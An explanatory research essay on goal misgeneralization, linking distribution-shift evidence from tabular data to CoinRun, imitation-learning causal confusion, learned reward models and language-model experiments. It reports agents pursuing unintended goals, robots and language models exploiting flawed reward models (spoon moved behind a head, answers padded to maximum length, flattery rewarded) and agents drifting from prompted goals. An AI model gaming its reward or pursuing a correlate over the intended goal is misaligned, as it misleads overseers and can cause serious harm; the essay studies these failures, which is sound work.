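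Choosing benchmark datasets by natural interventions, such as a pandemic, is fairer than searching for datasets where ordinary training fails. A researcher who chooses data from before and after a pandemic has reason to expect relationships to change, but doesn't know in advance which model will do better. If models using causal features did better on most datasets chosen this way, that would be good evidence that causal features help when large changes occur, but it wouldn't show how often a typical developer faces changes that large.

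Researchers also disagree about what counts as a broken shortcut. Salaudeen and colleagues acknowledge the view that a correlation isn't spurious if it holds on average in the new domain. They reply that a link between gender and occupation, for example, may hold in both the training and test data and still lead a recommendation system to treat some people badly. Average accuracy won't reveal this, so a developer who cares about those people should measure their results separately. Whether causal features would improve those results depends on why the model fails those people. If the data omit an important cause that varies between groups, removing the non-causal features could make the predictions worse for everyone.

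## What the evidence implies for arguments about goal misgeneralization

The models in the earlier sections make predictions and leave the actions to someone else. Developers also train agents, which choose actions themselves. In reinforcement learning, a common way to do this, the agent receives a numerical reward, and training makes the actions that led to high reward more likely. The agent may then learn to pursue something that merely accompanied the reward. Goal misgeneralization is when a trained agent competently pursues an unintended goal in new situations, after behaving as intended in training. The argument that this may happen has four premises:

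1. In training, several goals would earn about as much reward as the intended one.
2. The agent may learn one of those other goals, a correlate of the intended goal.
3. In deployment, the correlate separates from the intended goal.
4. The agent is still capable enough to pursue the goal it learned.

*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) calls the first situation goal-environment ambiguity and proves that training under it may produce an agent that misgeneralizes. The proof does not establish how likely this is.

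The evidence on causal predictors gives no reason to doubt that agents learn correlates of their goals. Ordinary training uses whatever predicts the outcome, including the outcome's own effects. The evidence does bear on the third premise, that these correlates stop tracking the goal in a new setting. If a blood-pressure label still helps to predict diabetes in a new population, perhaps the correlates of an agent's goal usually keep tracking it too.

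But a correlate can stop tracking a goal either because the environment changes for reasons unrelated to the agent, as when a hospital replaces its record system, or because the agent's own actions break the correlation. The tabular datasets contain only the first kind of change.

### CoinRun

*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) gave the first experimental demonstrations of goal misgeneralization. One uses CoinRun, a simple video game in which the agent starts on the left and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. The only reward is 10 for reaching the coin. The agent trained for 200 million time steps on 100,000 randomly generated levels, and the coin was always at the right-hand end, next to a wall.

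Langosco and colleagues then put the coin in random places. The agent still avoided the obstacles and ran to the right-hand end, generally ignoring the coin. Even an agent that ignores the coin sometimes runs into it, so they calculated how often that would happen if the coin were invisible. The trained agent missed the coin less often than this baseline, so it may have learned a little about coins. *CoinRun* (2023), which repeats the experiment, also reports a small advantage for the standard agent, 3.63%, but suggests that the agent may just be better at avoiding monsters, lava and getting stuck.

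The agent improved greatly when just 2% of its 100,000 training levels, or about 2,000, had randomly placed coins. An agent that always ran to the right would lose at most 2% of the total available reward, so a small difference in reward was enough to change what the agent learned. In *Goal Misgeneralization*, Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) found that spreading the coins over the rightmost 20% of each level also made the agent seek coins anywhere. In a maze game, though, Langosco and colleagues had to vary the position of a piece of cheese over a fairly large area before the agent stopped using location as a substitute for the cheese.

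Moving the coin at random breaks the link between location and reward, just as shuffling X2 does in the proof of the theorem about causal parents. The third premise is therefore true by design. The CoinRun experiment shows that an agent can learn a correlate and stay competent when the correlate fails, but it can't show how often correlates fail outside experiments.

The CoinRun agent also differs from the all-features predictors that did well on tabular data. Those predictors used effects of the outcome alongside its causes, whereas the agent relied almost entirely on location. This makes it more like the models that used only the effects and predicted poorly. Location predicted the reward perfectly in training, so the agent had nothing to gain by also learning about the coin. A survey rarely contains such a perfect substitute, so models of survey data tend to combine many columns. The tabular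 results are therefore some evidence that a model can safely use a correlate in addition to the intended goal, but not that it can safely replace the goal with a correlate.

### Which correlate an agent learns

It is hard to predict which correlate an agent will learn. Langosco and colleagues trained one agent to reach a yellow line in a maze, then offered it a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem 89% of the time, so colour mattered more than shape. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) trained 108 maze agents to reach objects such as a red cross and found that shape usually mattered more than colour.

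Their agents nevertheless behaved coherently outside training. Brown and Young scored the objects separately for each agent, based on its choices between some pairs of objects. For 89.73% of the remaining pairs, the scores correctly predicted which object the agent would choose more often. This supports the fourth premise, at least in mazes. Preferences from a first stage of training also persisted after a second stage with a different goal, so adding varied levels late in training may work less well than including them from the start.

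An agent's parts can also learn different correlates. The CoinRun agent has a component called a critic, which estimates future reward. Its estimates were highest near the end wall, and a visible coin made no discernible difference to them. But when Langosco and colleagues let the agent pass through the wall, it kept running right all 114 times it reached the wall.

### When more information makes an agent worse

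In imitation learning, a model learns to copy an expert's actions from recordings. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) describes a car whose dashboard has a light that comes on when the driver brakes. A model that sees the dashboard may learn to brake only when the light is on, although the light is an effect of braking.

Ordinary testing wouldn't reveal this, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose a driver brakes twice in 100 seconds, for five seconds each time, and the light shows whether the driver was braking a second earlier. The rule "brake if the light is on" is wrong only in the first second of each stop and the first second after it, so it is 96% accurate on the recording. But when a model following this rule drives the car, the light is off at the start and the model never brakes, because the light comes on only after braking.

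de Haan and colleagues found the same pattern in several simple control tasks and video games when they added the expert's previous action to the model's input. In Pong, the model with this extra information predicted the expert's held-out actions better and played worse. *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* objects that these are simplified environments with a correlate added by hand. But de Haan and colleagues also cite a driving simulation by Wang and colleagues in which the extra information was just the car's recent path:

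| Input | Prediction error (perplexity) on held-out recordings | Distance driven | Interventions | Collisions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| With recent path | 0.834 | 144.92 | 2.94 | 6.49 |
| Without it | 0.989 | 268.95 | 1.30 | 3.38 |

This is the opposite of the tabular result, where extra columns almost always helped in new domains. An imitator's action changes what it sees next, whereas predicting someone's income doesn't change the other columns in a census file. A correlate that was reliable in the expert's recordings can therefore fail as soon as the imitator takes over, even on the same road.

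### When an agent optimizes a learned reward

Developers often can't write down a reward for what they want, so they train a reward model on people's choices between pairs of behaviours, and then train an agent to score well on that model. Tien, He and colleagues tested this method in *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning* (2022), using simulated robots and 52,326 synthetic preferences per task. They compared agents trained on the learned reward with agents trained on the true one.

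| Task | Reward model's accuracy on held-out preferences | Success with learned reward | Success with true reward |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Reach a target | 96.6% | 10% | 83% |
| Feed a person | 97.6% | 60% | 99% |
| Scratch an itch | 92.8% | 1% | 97% |

In the feeding task, the spoon nearly always approached the person's mouth from the front in the training data. The reward model therefore learned to give a higher score the further back the spoon was, rather than the closer it was to the mouth. The two rules agree until the spoon reaches the mouth, after which the learned rule rewards moving it behind the person's head. The reward model gave the agent trained on it an average score of 277, compared with 124 for the agent trained on the true reward, so the first agent had optimized the learned reward successfully by finding behaviour that the reward model overrated.

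Removing features that didn't affect the true reward greatly improved the reaching robot's performance but only slightly improved the reward model's accuracy on held-out preferences. Nastl and Hardt found no comparable benefit from dropping non-causal columns.

This failure differs from the one in CoinRun because the reward itself was wrong. In CoinRun, the reward was correct, but the agent learned the wrong goal from it. In both cases, though, a correlate of the intended goal separates from it, and Tien and colleagues found that optimization itself moved the robots away from the reward model's training data.

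Similar problems occur with language models. According to *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (2025), reward models give higher scores for length, formatting and flattery, which correlate with good answers but don't make them good. In an experiment in *Causally-Enhanced Reinforcement Policy Optimization* (2025), a model trained without the paper's causal correction wrote longer and longer answers until it reached the maximum length. Length might remain a fairly good sign of quality across groups of human writers, but not when a training algorithm makes answers as long as possible.

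### Recent tests on language models

The experiments with games and robots used small networks, and most are several years old. Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues (2026), in *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies*, tested language models. They fine-tuned a small model, Gemma 3 1B, to answer multiple-choice questions in one of two roles. As Alice, it answered questions labeled A and refused those labeled B. As Bob, it did the opposite. After fine-tuning, the model took each role about half the time.

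Reinforcement learning then rewarded the model for correct answers, using only questions with the label A. The model became Alice almost every time. Its accuracy rose from 40% to 63% on A and fell from 40% to zero on B, although the questions were identical apart from the label. The same pattern appeared in other models, including one with 27 billion parameters. In a version with years as labels, training on tasks from 2025 and then on tasks from 2026 didn't improve performance on tasks from 2027.

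This experiment shows that reward on one set of tasks can select behaviour that fails on another, even when the model can do both. But Barzdukas and colleagues put the two roles into the model beforehand, so the experiment is not evidence that ordinary training creates such roles. They acknowledge that natural failures may look different. Refusing to answer is also a much weaker example of pursuing a goal than running to the end of a level.

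*Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026) similarly induces a shortcut by filtering restaurant reviews so that every positive review in the training set mentions ambiance and no negative one does. The test set has 4,279 reviews that break this pattern, so the original data contained plenty of counterexamples. Training on all of it would have favored the shortcut much less.

*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) describes a more natural correlate. A language-model agent moved through small grids towards a goal. It succeeded every time it needed a key to open a door, but keys that opened nothing also influenced its route. The paper conjectures that the model had learned to associate keys with progress in games. In one test, the useless key lay on one of two equally short paths, so going for it did not lengthen the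 route. An agent can be drawn to a correlate that no longer helps it reach its goal and still do what the user wants.

Studies of goal drift instead test whether an agent keeps a goal given in a prompt. *Inherited Goal Drift* (2026) found that recent models acting as simulated stock traders mostly kept their goal, even under adversarial pressure, but often drifted if their context began with the record of a weaker agent that had drifted. This is relevant to whether agents are reliable, but it doesn't show which goals they learned in training.

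### Must a robust agent learn a causal model?

*Robust agents learn causal world models* (Richens and Everitt, 2024) proves a theorem that seems to favour causal methods. The agent in the theorem sees some facts about its environment, makes one decision and receives a utility that depends on both. Its regret in a domain is how far its expected utility falls short of the best possible there. The domains differ by interventions that set a variable to a fixed value or change it by a fixed rule, and by random mixtures of these. The agent knows which intervention has taken place.

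If the agent has zero regret under every such intervention, then in almost all environments its decisions are enough to reconstruct the complete causal graph and all the probabilities for the variables that affect its utility. If its regret is small, the reconstruction is approximate and may miss weak causal links.

The diabetes example shows how decisions can reveal causes. In State A, 20% of former smokers and 10% of everyone else have diabetes, and the overall rate is 12%. Assume that there is no confounding. An agent has to guess whether a random person has diabetes, without seeing any of that person's features. Now imagine an intervention that gives diabetes to a random share p of the population. If a share q would have had it anyway, the best guess changes from "no" to "yes" when

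p + (1 − p)q = 0.5

| Second intervention | Diabetes rate q | Value of p at which the best guess changes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Everyone has smoked | 20% | 37.5% |
| Nobody has smoked | 10% | 44.4% |
| Everyone gets the high-blood-pressure label | 12% | 43.2% |
| Nobody gets the label | 12% | 43.2% |

Someone can calculate the four rates just by observing when the agent changes its guess, and can learn from them that smoking affects diabetes and the label doesn't. An agent that guesses correctly in every case must have this information in some form.

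This is consistent with the tabular results, because the theorem applies to agents that do well under a very large set of interventions, while each model in the sixteen-task comparison was tested on one new domain. A model can predict incomes in New England well even if it would fail under some other changes to the economy.

An agent with a causal model can still use effects as predictors. In the earlier example, Y = X1 + e and X2 = Y + n. Suppose that X2 shifts by a known amount d. The best predictor is then (X1 + X2 − d)/2, with an error of 0.5. A predictor that uses only the cause, X1, has an error of 1, so its regret is 0.5. The agent can use its causal knowledge to correct X2 for the shift, and an agent that dropped X2 would fail the theorem's condition.

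Richens and Everitt also say their theorem doesn't mean that ordinary training produces a causal model. Data from one domain usually aren't enough to determine whether X causes Y or Y causes X, and no algorithm can guarantee low regret under shifts in both variables without determining which is true. The CoinRun agent trained on 100,000 levels, but the coin was at the end of every one, so the agent couldn't have learned from them whether the goal was the coin or the end of the level.

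An accurate causal model wouldn't settle which goal an agent pursues. Richens and Everitt's theorem keeps the utility function fixed, and by its converse, a causal model is enough to find good decisions for any utility that depends on the modelled variables. An agent could therefore use the same model to pursue an unintended goal more competently. Low regret on the intended goal under every shift would rule out goal misgeneralization. The theorem doesn't cover agents whose actions change the environment that determines their utility, as in CoinRun, though Richens and Everitt expect it can be extended to them.

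### People who change their features to gain a score

The tabular evidence supports one reply to the argument about goal misgeneralization. Correlates often remain predictive across states or hospitals, so an agent that has learned one may work well in many new places. This reply is much weaker when someone has a reason to change the correlate.

Miller, Milli and Hardt (2019), in *Strategic Classification is Causal Modeling in Disguise*, study how people adapt to a decision rule, treating each adaptation as an intervention on the person's features. A software company might, for example, favour applicants who contribute to open-source projects. If contributing makes people better engineers, applicants who contribute more will improve. If good engineers just tend to contribute more, extra contributions will raise an applicant's score without raising their skill. The paper calls a rule's effect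 "improvement" if people's responses raise the average true outcome, and "gaming" otherwise.

In the example with X1, Y and X2, let Y be skill and X2 be contributions, and suppose that the company uses the score (X1 + X2)/2. Applicants can raise X2 by d at a cost of kd²/2. They gain d/2 in score, so the best choice for them is d = 1/(2k). The company's error then becomes 0.5 + d²/4:

| Cost k | Increase in X2 | Error of (X1 + X2)/2 |
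| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.56 |
| 0.25 | 2 | 1.5 |
| 0.05 | 10 | 25.5 |

A score based on X1 alone has an error of 1 in every row. Applicants could try to raise X1 too, but X1 causes skill, so their skill would also rise. As contributions become easier to fake, the shift grows without limit, even if no hospital or survey changes. This is the case where the theorem favours causal features.

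In this simple version, everyone raises X2 by the same amount, so the company could subtract d once it had seen how some new employees performed. That wouldn't work if raising X2 were harder for some applicants than for others, because the score would then partly measure how easily each applicant could inflate it.

However, using an effect of the outcome doesn't always encourage gaming. Miller and colleagues show this with the same three variables and a score that depends only on X2. If changing X1 and X2 takes separate effort, and each change costs half its square, applicants raise X2 by 1 and their skill stays the same. Now suppose that changing both together is cheaper, so that raising X1 by a and X2 by b costs

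(1.25a² − 1.5ab + 1.25b²)/2

The best response is then to raise X1 by 0.75 and X2 by 1.25, which raises skill by 0.75. The result depends on which way of raising the score takes the least effort. Miller and colleagues also prove that designing rules that encourage improvement is, in general, as hard as discovering the causal graph.

The same reasoning applies to an AI agent that optimizes a correlate of the intended task. The two stay correlated as long as doing the task is the easiest way to raise the correlate. A more capable agent may find easier ways, so good behaviour from a weaker agent is limited evidence about a stronger one. This only matters if the agent can influence the correlate. The CoinRun agent couldn't move the coin away from the wall, and would presumably have kept collecting coins if the experimenters hadn't moved them.

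The tabular evidence is a reasonable, though indirect, guide to how often a correlate fails when the agent can't influence it. The experiments by Tien and colleagues are much more relevant when the agent can push the correlate to extremes, because they include optimization, which is absent from the survey and hospital data.

### Rare and costly failures

Most of the tabular comparisons also use average accuracy, which counts every mistake equally. Suppose one agent completes 99% of ordinary tasks, but in one task in 1,000 a correlate of its goal no longer matches the goal, and the agent causes serious damage. Another agent completes only 95% of tasks but never causes damage. The first has the higher success rate, at 98.9%. But if a completed task is worth 1 and each case of damage is worth less than about −39, the second agent is better. A random test of 1,000 tasks would also have a 37%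 chance of including no damaging case.

Langosco and colleagues argue that goal misgeneralization may be more dangerous than a loss of ability, because a capable agent that pursues the wrong goal can bring about much worse outcomes than the accidents caused by an agent that has lost its abilities. The higher average accuracy of all-features predictors therefore doesn't show that agents can safely learn correlates, even if the correlates rarely fail.

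*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) proposes training agents to minimize their worst-case regret. This gives much more weight to rare levels where pursuing a correlate of the intended goal does not achieve the goal itself. The method still needs such levels in training. If the coin is next to the wall in every level a developer can generate, an agent that runs to the wall has zero regret in all of them.
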